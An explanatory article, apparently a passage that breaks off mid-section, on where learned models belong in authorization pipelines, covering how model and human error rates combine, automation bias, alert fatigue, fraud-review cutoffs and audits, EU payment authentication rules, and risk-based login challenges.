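# Where a learned model should sit in an authorization pipeline: advisor, filter or final decider

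## Three places for a model in an approval process

An authorization pipeline is the ordered series of checks that a request goes through before it takes effect. Card payments, logins, hospital drug orders, social network posts, and commands that an AI agent tries to run on its user's computer all go through one. Some checks are fixed rules, which ordinary code applies and which always give the same answer to the same input. Others are done by people or by learned models, which are programs that learn their behavior from examples and return a score or a verdict.

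A model can go in three places. As an advisor, it gives a score or recommendation, but a person or a rule decides every request. As a filter, it settles some requests itself and sends the rest to another decider. As a final decider, its approval or refusal takes effect without anyone else's agreement. In a simple worked example with the same model and the same human reviewer, the number of bad requests that get through ranges from 1 to 14 out of 50 depending on the arrangement, and the number of cases the person reads ranges from 0 to 10,000.

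### One request, start to finish

Alice wants to keep a library book for two more weeks, so she presses a button on the library's website. The website does not hold the lending policy, so it sends the request to a separate program, which checks the policy and returns yes or no. The website then extends the loan or doesn't. NIST, the US standards agency, calls the program that makes the decision the "policy decision point" and the website that carries it out the "policy enforcement point."

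The technical standard *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) sets a common format for the exchange between the enforcement point and the decision point. The enforcement point sends a subject (Alice), an action (extend the loan by two weeks), a resource (the book) and, optionally, context such as the time of day or the request's location. The decision point replies with true or false and can add a reason or instructions, such as to log in again with stronger proof of identity. If the reply is false, the enforcement point must block the request. An error on a particular request also counts as false by default.

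The standard doesn't specify how the decision point reaches its answer. A table of rules, a librarian or a neural network could produce it, and the website would receive the same true or false from each. So the message format doesn't show how much power a model has. That depends on what happens between the question and the answer, and above all on whether the model's output goes straight to the enforcement point or to somebody who can disagree with it.

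### What a filter decides

Suppose the library trains a model to predict which borrowers will not bring their books back. If a librarian reads the model's score and then rules on every extension, the model is an advisor. It is also an advisor if a fixed rule does the ruling and uses the score as one input among several. (If the rule looks at nothing except the score, the label is a stretch: the model has settled the matter and the rule only relays the result.)

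The model is a filter if the website extends every loan that the model rates as safe and sends the others to the librarian. A filter can also have two cutoffs. It then approves requests with low risk scores, refuses those with high ones, and leaves the middle range, called the review band, to a person.

A model used as a filter makes the final decision on every request it does not pass on for review. The librarian, for example, cannot reverse an extension that never reached the desk. The word "filter" can hide this because it suggests that the real decision comes later, which is true only of the requests passed on. Calling the whole arrangement "human-reviewed" is also accurate only for the requests a person sees, which may be a small fraction of the total.

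### Error rates and how they combine

The base rate is the share of all requests that should be stopped. The miss rate (or false-negative rate) is the share of those requests that get approved. The false-block rate (or false-positive rate) is the share of legitimate requests that get stopped. The escalation rate is the share of all requests sent to a more careful decider, usually a human.

Suppose a model misses a fraction m of bad requests and a person misses a fraction h. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so the person is equally likely to miss a bad request whether or not the model misses it.

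Under one arrangement, either of them can block. A bad request then gets through only if the model misses it and the person misses it as well. The model lets through a share m of the bad requests, the person lets through a share h of those, and the combined miss rate is

m × h.

Under the other arrangement, the person sees only what the model flags, and decides. Now a bad request has two ways through. The model can miss it, which happens with probability m, and then nobody looks. Or the model can flag it, with probability 1 − m, and the person can approve it anyway, with probability h. The combined miss rate is

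m + (1 − m)h.

This number never falls below m, because even a perfect reviewer, with h = 0, catches none of the model's misses.

Under the standard by Gazitt and colleagues, a batch of questions can stop at the first denial, which works like the "and" operator in programming, or at the first permit, which works like "or". Two deciders in a row follow the same pattern. When either can block, a request needs a yes from the model *and* the person. When the person reviews only the requests the model flags, a yes from the model *or* the person is enough. Adding a human reviewer to that kind of filter therefore gives requests a second way to be approved, whereas most people expect human review to be an extra check.

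The effect on false blocks is the opposite. Suppose the model's false-block rate is f and the person's is g. If either can block, the combined rate is f + (1 − f)g, because a good request has two chances to be stopped. If the person reviews only requests the model flags, the combined rate is f × g, because both must wrongly block the request.

Suppose 50 out of 10,000 requests are bad, a base rate of 0.5%. The model misses 10% of the bad requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the good ones, while a human reviewer misses 20% and wrongly blocks 5%.

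| Arrangement | Bad requests approved (of 50) | Good requests blocked (of 9,950) | Requests a person reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone, no model | 10 | 498 | 10,000 |
| Advisor; the person blocks if either objects | 1 | 592 | 10,000 |
| Advisor; the person always follows the model | 5 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Filter; the model's refusals are final and the person checks its approvals | 1 | 592 | 9,856 |
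| Filter; the model's approvals are final and the person decides the flagged requests | 14 | 5 | 145 |
| Final decider; no person | 5 | 100 | 0 |

A filter whose approvals are final lets through 14 bad requests, more than the model would approve alone (5) or the person would approve alone (10), even though neither performs worse than usual. The person never sees the 5 bad requests that the model misses, and approves 9 of the 45 that it catches. The reviewer also rescues about 95 good requests, reducing wrongful refusals from 100 to 5. Leaving wages aside, the review is worthwhile as long as one bad approval does less harm than about ten wrongful refusals.

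If either the model or the person can block a request, the process stops 4 more bad requests than the model alone, but it also blocks about 490 more good ones and requires a person to read nearly everything. That could be reasonable for large bank transfers but would be clearly excessive for library books.

The advisor's results can vary widely because they depend on how the reviewer uses its advice. If the reviewer blocks a case whenever they or the model object, the miss rate is the lowest in the table. A reviewer who always agrees with the model gets exactly the same results as the final decider, but still has to read 10,000 cases.

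The low base rate of bad requests also means that most of the requests flagged for the reviewer are good. The model wrongly flags only 1% of good requests, but good requests outnumber bad ones by 199 to 1, so about 100 of its roughly 145 flags are false alarms. A reviewer who concludes that the model's flags are usually wrong is correct, even though the model is more accurate than the reviewer.

### Why independence fails

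Everything above treats h as a fixed property of the person, the same for every request, whatever the model did first. It isn't.

Part of the problem is that some bad requests are hard to spot. In the vision experiment reported in *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, people searched the same displays twice. On displays that mixed easy and hard targets, they missed the same target both times on 12.8% of displays, compared with the 6.8% expected from random slips. This happened especially with the hard targets. The experiment compared people only with themselves, and a model may well miss different things. But where a person and a model find the same requests hard, m × h underestimates how often both miss a bad request. If the model's 5 misses in the worked example were requests that a person misses 60% of the time, 3 would get through instead of 1.

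The rest of the trouble comes from the arrangement itself, which changes how the person works.

**Automation bias** is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation when other available evidence shows it is wrong. The term comes from experiments that *Automation*, a report to NASA by the psychologist Skitka, describes as a four-year joint effort with Kathleen Mosier. The report separates omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not alert them to it, from commission errors, in which people follow a machine's instruction without checking it or despite what their other instruments show.

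The formula m × h fails because of omission errors. Skitka had 80 students monitor gauges and a map in a simple flight simulation, half of them with an automated aid that announced events. The aid failed to announce 6 events out of 100. Students with the aid knew that it was fallible and that the gauges were always right, but they still missed 2.44 of those 6 events on average, while students without it missed 0.18. The person's miss rate, h, was therefore about 41% on the cases the machine missed, whereas measuring people working alone would have given 3%. Students with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84, but they did worse on the events the aid missed, which are the cases where the pipeline needs the second decider.

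The obvious remedies had little effect. In a follow-up with 144 students, adding a second crew member made no difference to either kind of error, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" next to each instruction. Training that explained the two errors reduced commission errors but not omission errors. The participants were undergraduates at a simulator, but professionals may not do much better. A literature review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found complacency toward automation in both novices and experts, especially when other tasks compete for attention, and found that simple practice does not cure it. This is why CSET's policy study *AI Safety and Automation Bias* treats the bias as a threat to a user's meaningful control of an AI system, since the user can still refuse but stops doing so.

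**Alert fatigue** is the tendency of people to pay less attention to warnings or approval prompts as their number grows. *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, 2009) credits a 2001 article by Peterson and Bates with describing how alerts take up so much time and mental energy that people start to ignore the important ones along with the trivial ones. When it involves approval prompts, such as those from an AI agent that asks permission at every step, it is also called approval fatigue.

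Researchers do not agree on much beyond that core. A recent review, *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, set out to write a harmonized definition and found that many publications offer only a loose one or none. The mechanism is also disputed. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer for hospital staff, describes workers who become desensitized, which would suggest that any warning loses its effect with time. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested both desensitization and a rival explanation, overload, in the records of 112 primary-care clinicians. Each additional reminder per patient visit was associated with a 30% drop in the likelihood that a clinician would accept a reminder. Acceptance was also lower when a higher share of reminders were repeats for the same patient, but acceptance of newly introduced reminders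 did not decline steadily over the months. Neither finding is conclusive, because the desensitization test used only six reminders and the overload result is a correlation between clinicians. Still, they suggest that pipeline designers should focus on reducing the volume and repetition of alerts, more than on how long each alert has been in use.

Fatigue makes h rise with the escalation rate, and the harm this does depends on where the reviewer sits in the process. In the extreme case, a tired reviewer approves everything and h = 1. If the model's refusals are final, its 10% miss rate still holds and 5 bad requests get through. If the reviewer decides the flagged requests, all 50 get through, because the reviewer also approves the 45 that the model correctly flagged.

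**The rare-target effect** is the tendency to miss targets more often when they rarely appear. Vision scientists call it the low-prevalence effect, and *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) credits it to a 2005 paper by Wolfe and colleagues. The usual explanation is that people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and demand stronger evidence before they report a target.

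The effect also occurs outside the laboratory. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary workload of a hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancers stayed at about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in one sitting, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12% of the same cancers. Besides the higher prevalence, the second reading was visibly a study, and no patient's care depended on it. But one would expect radiologists to try harder when the patients seem real, which would reduce misses in the ordinary workload.

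Putting a model ahead of a person changes how rare bad requests are among those the person sees. In the worked example, a person working alone faces one bad request in 200. A person who checks the model's approvals faces one in about 2,000, because the model has already removed most of the bad ones, while a person who decides the flagged requests faces nearly one in three. It therefore makes little sense to use the same miss rate, h, for all three. If we borrow the mammogram figures as a rough stand-in, with h at 30% where bad requests are rare and 12% where they are common, the person alone approves 15 bad requests and the filter with flagged review approves about 10. With h fixed at 20%, the filter had done worse, approving 14 against 10, so the ranking of the two arrangements can depend on an effect that neither formula includes.

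### Four questions for any pipeline

What a model can do in an approval process depends on who can approve a request, who can refuse one, and whether a refusal is binding. The label an organization gives its model is a poor guide to this. If the model's approval is enough by itself, later reviewers cannot stop the bad requests it approves. If the model is an advisor, its objection stops a request only if a person acts on it, and that person may have stopped reading the objections long ago.

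A reviewer's error rate depends on how many requests reach them, what share of those requests are bad, and what recommendation is already attached. These factors drive alert fatigue, the rare-target effect and automation bias, respectively, so an error rate measured under other conditions is a poor guide to how the reviewer will perform in this process.

The last factor is *who is trying to get past*. Error rates are averages over the requests that happened to arrive, but an opponent can choose what to send. Someone who finds a form of bad request that the model always approves can send only that form, and for those requests m is 1. In the worked example, a final decider then approves all 50 bad requests. So does a filter whose approvals are final, because the person never sees them. If a person has to agree to every approval, and still judges independently with a 20% miss rate, 10 get through.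 That reduction requires the extra 490 wrongful blocks and the thousands of readings that looked wasteful before.

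## Card payments: approve, review or decline by score

An online shop has a few seconds to decide whether the person typing in a card number owns the card. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes how one large, unnamed merchant does this. A model scores each order's fraud risk from 0 to 1000. The merchant automatically approves orders that score below 500 and rejects those above 617, and human analysts review the ones in between. Of 231,362 orders from autumn 2019, 82.1% scored below 500 and 3.2% above 617, leaving nearly 15% for review. Fixed rules written for this merchant sent analysts another 6.2% of orders, from outside that range.

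The model therefore makes the final decision on roughly four orders in five. Inside the band it is only an advisor. The analyst sees its score next to the addresses, the items, the location of the buyer's internet connection and the card's history. The analyst can then approve the order, decline it or escalate it to a senior analyst, who researches further or contacts the customer. Fraud is common enough in the band, at about 15% of orders, that the rare-target effect should do little harm there.

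### What analysts gained from the score

Amarasinghe and colleagues gave past orders from the band to three professional fraud analysts, the only ones available. The analysts judged 500 orders under each of seven conditions. In the first they saw only the order's details, and in the second they also saw the model's score. The last five added an explanation that listed the six features with the most influence on the score. Three of these explanations were real and came from well-known methods (TreeSHAP, TreeInterpreter and LIME). The other two were placebos that listed random features or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the order's timestamp.

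| What the analysts saw | Regret | Seconds per decision | Fraud missed | Good orders blocked | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 9.5% | 79.2 | 51.4% | 18.7% | 5.9% |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 50.7% | 12.0% | 2.2% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 61.6% | 10.6% | 3.2% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 59.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 61.3% | 8.0% | 2.6% |
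| Score and random features | 9.0% | 56.3 | 61.3% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| Score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 | 70.1% | 9.5% | 1.6% |

Regret is the share of the revenue from a perfect set of decisions that the analysts' mistakes cost the merchant. With the researchers' chosen weights, it is

(0.8 × value of good orders blocked + 3 × value of fraud approved) ÷ (4 × value of all good orders).

A good order is valued at four times its price because the customer is likely to come back and spend about three times as much again. Blocking it has a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing that future business, so the expected loss is 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times the price. Approving a fraud costs three times the price, because the merchant loses the goods, pays fees, risks penalties from card processors and may attract more fraud. Approving one fraud therefore costs nearly as much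 as wrongly blocking four good orders of the same price. The researchers chose these weights after the experiment, using the merchant's data and conversations with the analysts, so the weights are informed guesses.

That is why the analysts' accuracy rose from 76.6% to 82.2% when they saw the score, while regret fell only from 9.5% to 8.9%, which was not statistically significant. The score led them to block fewer good orders, which is the cheaper mistake, but they missed about half of the fraud with or without it. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the model picks up the same signals as the analysts, so its score adds little new information. If so, their errors overlap, which makes a second decider worth less than the formula m × h implies.

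The clearest gain was in speed, but most of it depends on one assumption. The researchers added 600 seconds to the decision time of every escalated order for the senior analyst's work, and assumed that the senior analyst was always right. When the escalation rate fell from 5.9% to 2.2%, the time this penalty added to the average fell from about 35 seconds to about 13. Excluding the penalty, the average fell only from about 44 seconds to about 38, so around four fifths of the saving came from analysts asking for help less often. That saving is real if they needed less help. But the share of fraud they caught did not improve, and they said they were sure of their decision 24% of the time with the score, compared with 12% without it.

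Analysts were slower with explanations than with the score alone and, except with TreeInterpreter, declined fewer orders. The explanations did not significantly change regret, accuracy, either error rate or the escalation rate. Miss rates were higher in those rows, but each condition had only about 75 fraudulent orders, so a gap of ten percentage points is seven or eight orders. The explanations did make analysts more confident. With LIME, the method with the highest regret in the table, they were sure of their decision 36% of the time. Asking staff whether they liked the explanations would therefore have misled a merchant about whether they improved decisions.

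Three people are too few to show how analysts in general would behave. The conditions also came in a fixed sequence, so practice could explain part of the speed-up with the score. One analyst said the experiment was much less stressful than live work because there were far fewer orders and nobody told the analysts afterward which ones they had got wrong, as a manager would. Still, the design was a clear improvement on an earlier experiment by Jesus and colleagues with the same merchant and analysts, in which half the orders were fraudulent and performance was measured by accuracy. In that experiment, the score made analysts much less accurate, and explanations restored much of the lost accuracy. Both effects disappeared once the fraud rate was realistic.

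### How much people review today

The Merchant Risk Council's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026), from a trade association for payment and fraud staff, gives more recent figures from a survey of 1,278 professionals in 37 countries, carried out in November and December 2025 according to Visa's edition (2026). On average, merchants screen 21% of their online orders by hand, down from 25% in 2024, and decline 18% of those. The analysts in the experiment declined a similar share, 17%, when they had the score.

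The averages combine companies that review very different shares of their orders by hand. Members of the council, mostly large companies, review 8%, compared with 22% at other large companies. Pressure to review less is growing. Cutting operating costs is now the top priority for 29% of fraud professionals, up from 10% in 2024, and 52% of senior fraud professionals expect spending on staff to stay flat or fall.

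Staff numbers limit how wide a review band can be. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) describes a common setup with one cutoff, where the model flags as many of the highest-scoring cases as the team can handle, the system assigns them to analysts at random, and all other cases are approved. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) instead presents a method that assigns cases by predicting which analyst is likely to judge each one correctly, while respecting each person's workload. The method cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average, though the nine analysts were simulated.

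Merchants in the survey also estimated their false-block rates. About 65% put the rate between 2% and 10% of orders, 16% put it at 2% or lower, and 13% put it above 10%. These estimates are less trustworthy than the survey's other figures. The same merchants reject an average of only about 5% of orders on suspicion of fraud, so a false-block rate near 10% would be hard to reconcile with that average if both are shares of all orders. The most likely explanation is that many merchants don't know their false-block rate, because a blocked order leaves almost no evidence of whether it was legitimate.

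### Why a good score does not justify automation

To judge whether a cutoff is safe, a merchant has to know how the orders on each side of it turned out. The merchant learns of an approved fraud when the cardholder disputes the charge, which can take weeks. This is the problem of delayed labels, where a label is the true answer (fraud or not) for a past case. A blocked order produces no charge to dispute, so the merchant never finds out whether the customer was honest. This is the problem of selective labels, where the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe.

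Sorting orders by score this way leaves the merchant with poor evidence about its model. Evidence on approved orders, which score below 500, arrives late, and there is hardly any on orders declined for scoring above 617. When an analyst reviews an order between those scores and declines it, the order's label is only the analyst's opinion. A model trained on these records can keep repeating a mistake, because honest customers it wrongly blocks never appear in the data as honest.

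In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) shows that more data of the same kind cannot guarantee a limit on today's fraud rate before today's labels arrive. Suppose a merchant approves a batch of orders today and has none of their labels yet. The orders could all be honest or all be fraudulent. Everything the merchant has seen, including every score and every past label, is the same in both cases, so any procedure makes the same decision in both. If it guarantees that today's fraud rate is below some limit short of 100%, that guarantee is false when all the orders are fraudulent.

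Fraud can rise among low-scoring orders without changing the scores, so a merchant cannot use the scores alone to rule out even the implausible case that an entire day's approvals are fraudulent. Ruling it out requires an assumption about how fast fraud can change. The merchant should state that assumption openly and check how many orders can still be decided automatically under it.

### Automating only while random audits support it

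Deng's scheme lets the model decide orders automatically only as long as it keeps meeting error limits set by the merchant. For example, the merchant might require that at most 2% of automatically approved orders are fraudulent and at most 5% of automatically blocked ones are honest. The merchant also fixes a list of up to 40 possible cutoffs for each action, then picks orders at random for an audit, in which someone determines whether each order was fraudulent, regardless of its score. Because the orders are picked at random, the audits give a fair picture of every score range, including those where the model normally decides alone.

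For each possible cutoff, the scheme uses only those audits whose results have come in, and checks whether

U + L × age ≤ limit.

Here U is a cautious upper estimate of the error rate among the audited orders, age is the average age of those audits, and L is the fastest rate at which the merchant assumes errors could be growing. The scheme automates the widest range that passes and sends all other orders to people. If no range passes, people decide every order.

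The merchant needs many more audits to support a lower limit. Even if the audits find no errors, a single test at 95% confidence needs 149 audits to support a limit of 2% and 2,995 to support a limit of 0.1%. Stale evidence increases the number further. If L × age uses up half of the 2% limit, the test needs 299 audits.

In one of Deng's worked records, from a dataset of online payments called IEEE-CIS, a candidate range passed narrowly. The scheme had 6,643 completed audits for that range, with an average age of about 15 days, and 85 of them (1.28%) were frauds. With L, the allowance for daily growth in fraud, set to zero, the upper estimate was 1.906%, under the 2% limit. By the same formula, six more frauds among those audits would have disqualified the range. Assuming that fraud might be growing by 0.01 percentage points a day would also have disqualified it, although a narrower range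 could still have passed. That day the scheme approved 2,777 orders automatically, and 41 of them (1.48%) later proved fraudulent. People decided 490 more orders and also audited 308 of the automated ones.

The scheme's drawback is the work of doing those 308 audits. Deng counts them in the human workload, so the shares in this table add up to more than 100%. These results are for the case where fraud does not change over time (L = 0).

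| Dataset | Decided automatically | Read by a person | Fraud among automatic approvals | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS, online payments | 84.4% | 24.1% | 1.38% | 2% |
| ULB-Worldline, European card payments | 67.4% | 46.0% | 0.013% | 0.1% |
| Elliptic++, bitcoin transactions | 81.3% | 43.1% | 1.93% | 2% |

Auditing more orders can reduce the total share that people read, but only up to a point. On the IEEE-CIS data, with results arriving after three days, people read 27.0% of orders when the scheme audited 5% of them, 23.2% when it audited 10%, and 37.6% when it audited 30%. The scheme can't approve much by itself if it audits too few orders, but too many audits use up the time that automation was supposed to free. The share people read can also rise far above its average. On the ULB data, people read 46% of payments on average, but all of them in the busiest 5% of periods.

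Automation shrinks quickly when the merchant allows for rising fraud. If errors on the IEEE-CIS data could grow each day by 1% of the limit (0.02 percentage points), the automated share falls from 84.4% to 53.0%. At 2.5% of the limit it is 5.4%, and at 5% it is zero. Setting L, the assumed growth, too low in order to automate more is unsafe. In a simulation where errors were growing, assuming no growth led the scheme to approve unsafe ranges up to 99.96% of the time, against about 4% when the assumption was correct. Assuming too much growth was safe, but the scheme refused nearly every range, including the good ones.

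Neither card dataset ever provided enough evidence to justify automatic blocking. Only the bitcoin data did, and fraud is far more common there. By this standard, a merchant that rejects every order above a cutoff score may not have good evidence for doing so, and the customers it wrongly rejects are the ones least likely to show up in its records.

It is less clear how much the scheme improves on ordinary practice. Deng compared it with cutoffs that a merchant sets once from early audits and then leaves alone. On the IEEE-CIS data, the fixed cutoffs did about as well as the scheme, automating 81.9% of orders with 1.30% fraud among the approvals. On the ULB data, they automated 88.6%, compared with the scheme's 67.4%, and also stayed within the limit. Unlike fixed cutoffs, the scheme can withdraw permission when the evidence weakens, but it rarely had occasion to do so on these data. In the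 harshest test on a fourth dataset, of synthetic account applications, the scheme did not fall back to full human review, although Deng had specified in advance that it should.

The audits and delays were also simulated, with delays of at most seven days on the IEEE-CIS data and seven hours on the ULB data. An auditor who phones the cardholder could get results that quickly, but a merchant that waits for disputes could not. With 10% of ULB payments audited, the scheme had a usable permission 25.4% of the time when results were instant, but only 2.9% of the time when they took seven hours.

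### The EU's fraud-rate test

EU payment law has had a simpler rule of this type since 2019. Customers who pay online must normally pass strong customer authentication, which requires two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a phone. The transaction-risk exemption in Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389 lets a payment provider skip this step if its real-time analysis rates the payment as low-risk and its measured fraud rate is low enough. For online card payments, the fraud rate must be no higher than 0.13% to exempt payments of up to €100, 0.06% for up to €250 and 0.01% for up to €500. Payments above €500 do not qualify.

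Every quarter, the provider calculates the rate by dividing the value of fraudulent payments by the value of all payments of that type. If the rate is over the limit for two quarters in a row, the provider must stop using the exemption for that size of payment until the rate comes back down. As in Deng's scheme, the provider uses the score to identify payments that look safe, but whether it may act on the score depends on a separate record of outcomes.

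However, the record can hide high fraud among exempted payments because it covers all payments, including those where the customer gave extra proof. Suppose a provider exempts 30% of its payments by value and has 0.15% fraud among them, while the other 70% have 0.02%. The overall rate is 0.059%, which passes the test for payments of up to €250 even though fraud among the exempted payments is two and a half times the limit. Two quarters is also a long time to let a failing model continue. On the other hand, the rule measures fraud by value, which Deng's guarantee does not. On the ULB data, fraud's share of the money approved was about three times its share of the number of payments approved.

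The customer's bank can refuse the exemption and ask for the extra proof anyway. *Why retailers will lose millions on Black Friday*, in European Business Magazine, cites figures from the fraud-prevention company Ravelin indicating that 78% of merchants try to use some kind of exemption and that banks increasingly reject the requests. Ravelin sells tools for this problem, so it has an interest in describing it as serious.

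The EU is replacing the law behind these rules with a new directive (PSD3) and a new regulation (the PSR). *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reported on November 2 that the Council, which represents the member governments, had adopted its position on both on October 29, 2026, by 27 votes to 0. Parliament had not yet held its second reading, so neither text was law. According to *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, so in the second half of 2028 at the earliest. The regulation also strengthens the duty to monitor transactions. *PSD3 and PSR published*, by the law firm Matheson, describes the new measures on strong customer authentication as more detailed and prescriptive. Until the new rules apply, providers have to meet the existing limits.

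### Fraudsters learn faster than the merchant

A merchant may wait weeks to learn whether an approval was a mistake, while a fraudster learns within seconds whether an attempt worked. With enough stolen card numbers, the fraudster can vary the amount, address or device and see which orders go through, without knowing the score or the cutoff.

The most common form of such probing is card testing. Criminals make small purchases to find out which stolen card numbers still work. The Merchant Risk Council lists card testing among five kinds of fraud that each affected at least a third of merchants in the past year. The practice shows that attackers learn from approvals, but not that they have found any particular merchant's cutoff.

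Ordinary customers adapt too. In first-party misuse, a customer receives what they bought and then abuses the system, typically by disputing the charge. A score at checkout can detect little of this because the card and the buyer are both genuine. In the survey, 64% of merchants reported an increase, and the reason they chose most often, at 39%, was that consumers are learning to "game the system." That is the merchants' own theory, and other answers in the survey count against it. The share of fraudulent disputes that they attribute to first-party misuse fell from 20% to 17%, and only 38% of the council's members saw an increase.

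Random audits make probing harder because any order can be audited, however low its score. But they are slow to reveal a sudden attack. In the IEEE-CIS example, six more frauds among the audited orders would have disqualified the approved range. At an audit rate of 10%, that means about 60 more fraudulent orders overall, and the audit results take another three days to arrive. The guarantee also holds only if fraud grows no faster than the merchant assumed, and a group that finds a type of order that always goes through can exceed that rate in an afternoon.

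## Logins: asking for more proof when the risk score is high

When a login looks suspicious, a website can ask the user for more proof, such as a code sent to their phone. It can rarely have an analyst review the login, as a merchant can with a suspicious order, because the user is waiting and there are far too many logins.

Risk-based authentication asks for more proof than a password only when a login looks unusual. *Pump Up Password Security!* (Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a service that compares the device, network, location and other features of a login with the user's past logins to calculate a risk score. If the risk is low, the password is enough. If it is higher, the service asks for another proof of identity or sometimes blocks the login.

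The model here is a filter whose approvals are final. Unlike in the review band for card payments, users do the extra work, so staff numbers don't limit how many logins the service can question.

### Why a challenge allows a lower cutoff

Suppose a hijacked account costs a service $200, turning away a genuine user costs $20, and the delay from a challenge costs 50 cents. Let p be the probability that a login is an attack. If the service can only approve or refuse, refusing is cheaper when

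p × $200 > (1 − p) × $20,

which means p must be above 9.1%. Now suppose the service can also send a challenge that stops 95% of attackers and that every genuine user passes. Sending it is cheaper than approving when

0.95 × p × $200 > (1 − p) × $0.50,

or when p is above about 0.26%. The service can therefore question logins that are about 35 times less likely to be attacks than the ones it could afford to refuse. Refusing outright is still the cheapest choice when p is above about 66%, because 5% of attackers would pass the challenge.

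*Towards a Risk-Cost Model for Financial Adaptive Authentication* (2026) also assigns separate penalties to wrongful approvals, wrongful refusals and challenges. It adds a privacy penalty, which could be the number of personal details a challenge exposes.

### How the model scores a login

Freeman, Jain and colleagues (2016), in *Who Are You?*, carried out the first public evaluation of such a system, using data from LinkedIn. Their model compares how likely the login's features would be in an attack with how likely they would be if the real user were logging in. Few services have enough recorded attacks to estimate the first probability directly, so the model builds it from quantities that are easier to measure:

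score = ∏ₖ [p(attack | xₖ) × p(xₖ) ÷ p(xₖ | user)] × p(user | attack) ÷ p(user | genuine).

The symbol ∏ₖ means that the model multiplies the bracketed term for every feature xₖ, such as the network address or the browser. Inside the brackets, p(attack | xₖ) is the feature's reputation, for example how often a network address has been used for abuse. The next two terms are the feature's share of all logins and its share of this user's logins. Outside the brackets, the model divides the user's share of attacks by the user's share of genuine logins.

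Suppose 5% of all logins come from the browser Alice uses, but 90% of hers do. Leaving reputation aside, her browser multiplies the score by 0.05 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.06. If she logs in from a country that accounts for 2% of all logins but an estimated 0.1% of hers, the country multiplies it by 20. Even if she has never been there, the estimate must be above zero to avoid dividing by zero. Freeman and colleagues therefore reserve some probability for unseen values. They reserve more for a new address at a familiar internet provider than for one in a new country.

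The service compares the risk score with two cutoffs. It accepts logins below the lower one, refuses those above the upper one and asks for more proof in between.

The formula assumes that an attacker's device and location are unrelated to the victim's. That is reasonable for someone trying a long list of stolen passwords, but not for a phisher who copies the victim's browser. In simulations where the cutoff flagged 10% of genuine logins, the model caught 99% of attacks from a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) but only 74% of attacks by phishers who used the victim's browser type and an IP address in the victim's country. Without the reputation scores, it caught 19% of these phishing attacks.

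The model also caught 77% of a set of real account takeovers. A simple rule that flags any login from a new country caught about 7% of them, though it flagged only 3.7% of genuine logins. This comparison is biased against the rule because these attackers had already got past LinkedIn's defenses, which included a country check.

### How often real users are interrupted

Refusing one genuine login in ten would be unacceptable, but challenging that many might be acceptable, depending on how the challenges are spread across users. Wiefling and colleagues measured this at the Norwegian telecom company Telenor. They collected 31.3 million login attempts by 3.3 million users over a year and replayed the successful ones through Freeman's model, without its attack data. For each type of attacker, they set the cutoff to catch a given share of attacks and counted how often it would have challenged genuine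 users.

All the simulated attackers had the correct password. "Naive" attackers logged in from anywhere in the world, "VPN" attackers used an address in the victim's country, and "targeted" attackers also imitated the victim's likely location, device and browser. The table gives the median number of logins per challenge for users with 12 logins on record.

| Share of attacks caught | Naive attacker | VPN attacker | Targeted attacker |
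|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 2 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 99.5% | 4 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 99% | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 98% | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 95% | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 90% | never | 12 | 12 |

Most Telenor users had far fewer than 12 logins, so Wiefling and colleagues are generous in concluding that the system rarely asks for more proof. Users averaged 3.8 logins, and at that point, catching 99% of targeted attackers meant challenging the typical user at every second login. People who logged in once a week or less faced a challenge almost every time. That is a small burden for someone who logs in once a month, but such a user may have forgotten how to pass the challenge. *What's in Score for Website Users* (2021), an earlier study of a much smaller service, found that genuine users mostly faced no challenges when the cutoff caught less than 98% of targeted attackers.

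Real takeovers were harder to catch than simulated ones. Telenor's security team had identified 87 during the year. With a cutoff that caught 78% of them, the system asked users with 12 past logins for more proof about once every six logins. To catch 90%, it had to ask them at every login.

Those 87 takeovers were among 12.5 million successful logins. If one login in six led to a challenge, the service would send about 30,000 challenges for each known takeover it caught. Because known takeovers were so rare, the service would incur $15,000 in delays to prevent a $200 loss, at the prices in the example. The security team probably missed many takeovers, so the true ratio should be better, but it would have to be about 80 times better to break even.

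When Wiefling and colleagues added records of each user's failed logins, the model had to challenge genuine users more often to catch the same share of simulated attackers. But it got better at spotting the real takeovers, probably because attackers had tried those accounts before.

### What the challenges stop

As with any filter whose approvals are final, catching an attack is not enough, because a flagged attacker can still pass the challenge.

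*Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) measured how often challenges stopped attackers at Google. The researchers identified attackers' logins from 2018 and counted the challenges that the attackers failed or abandoned.

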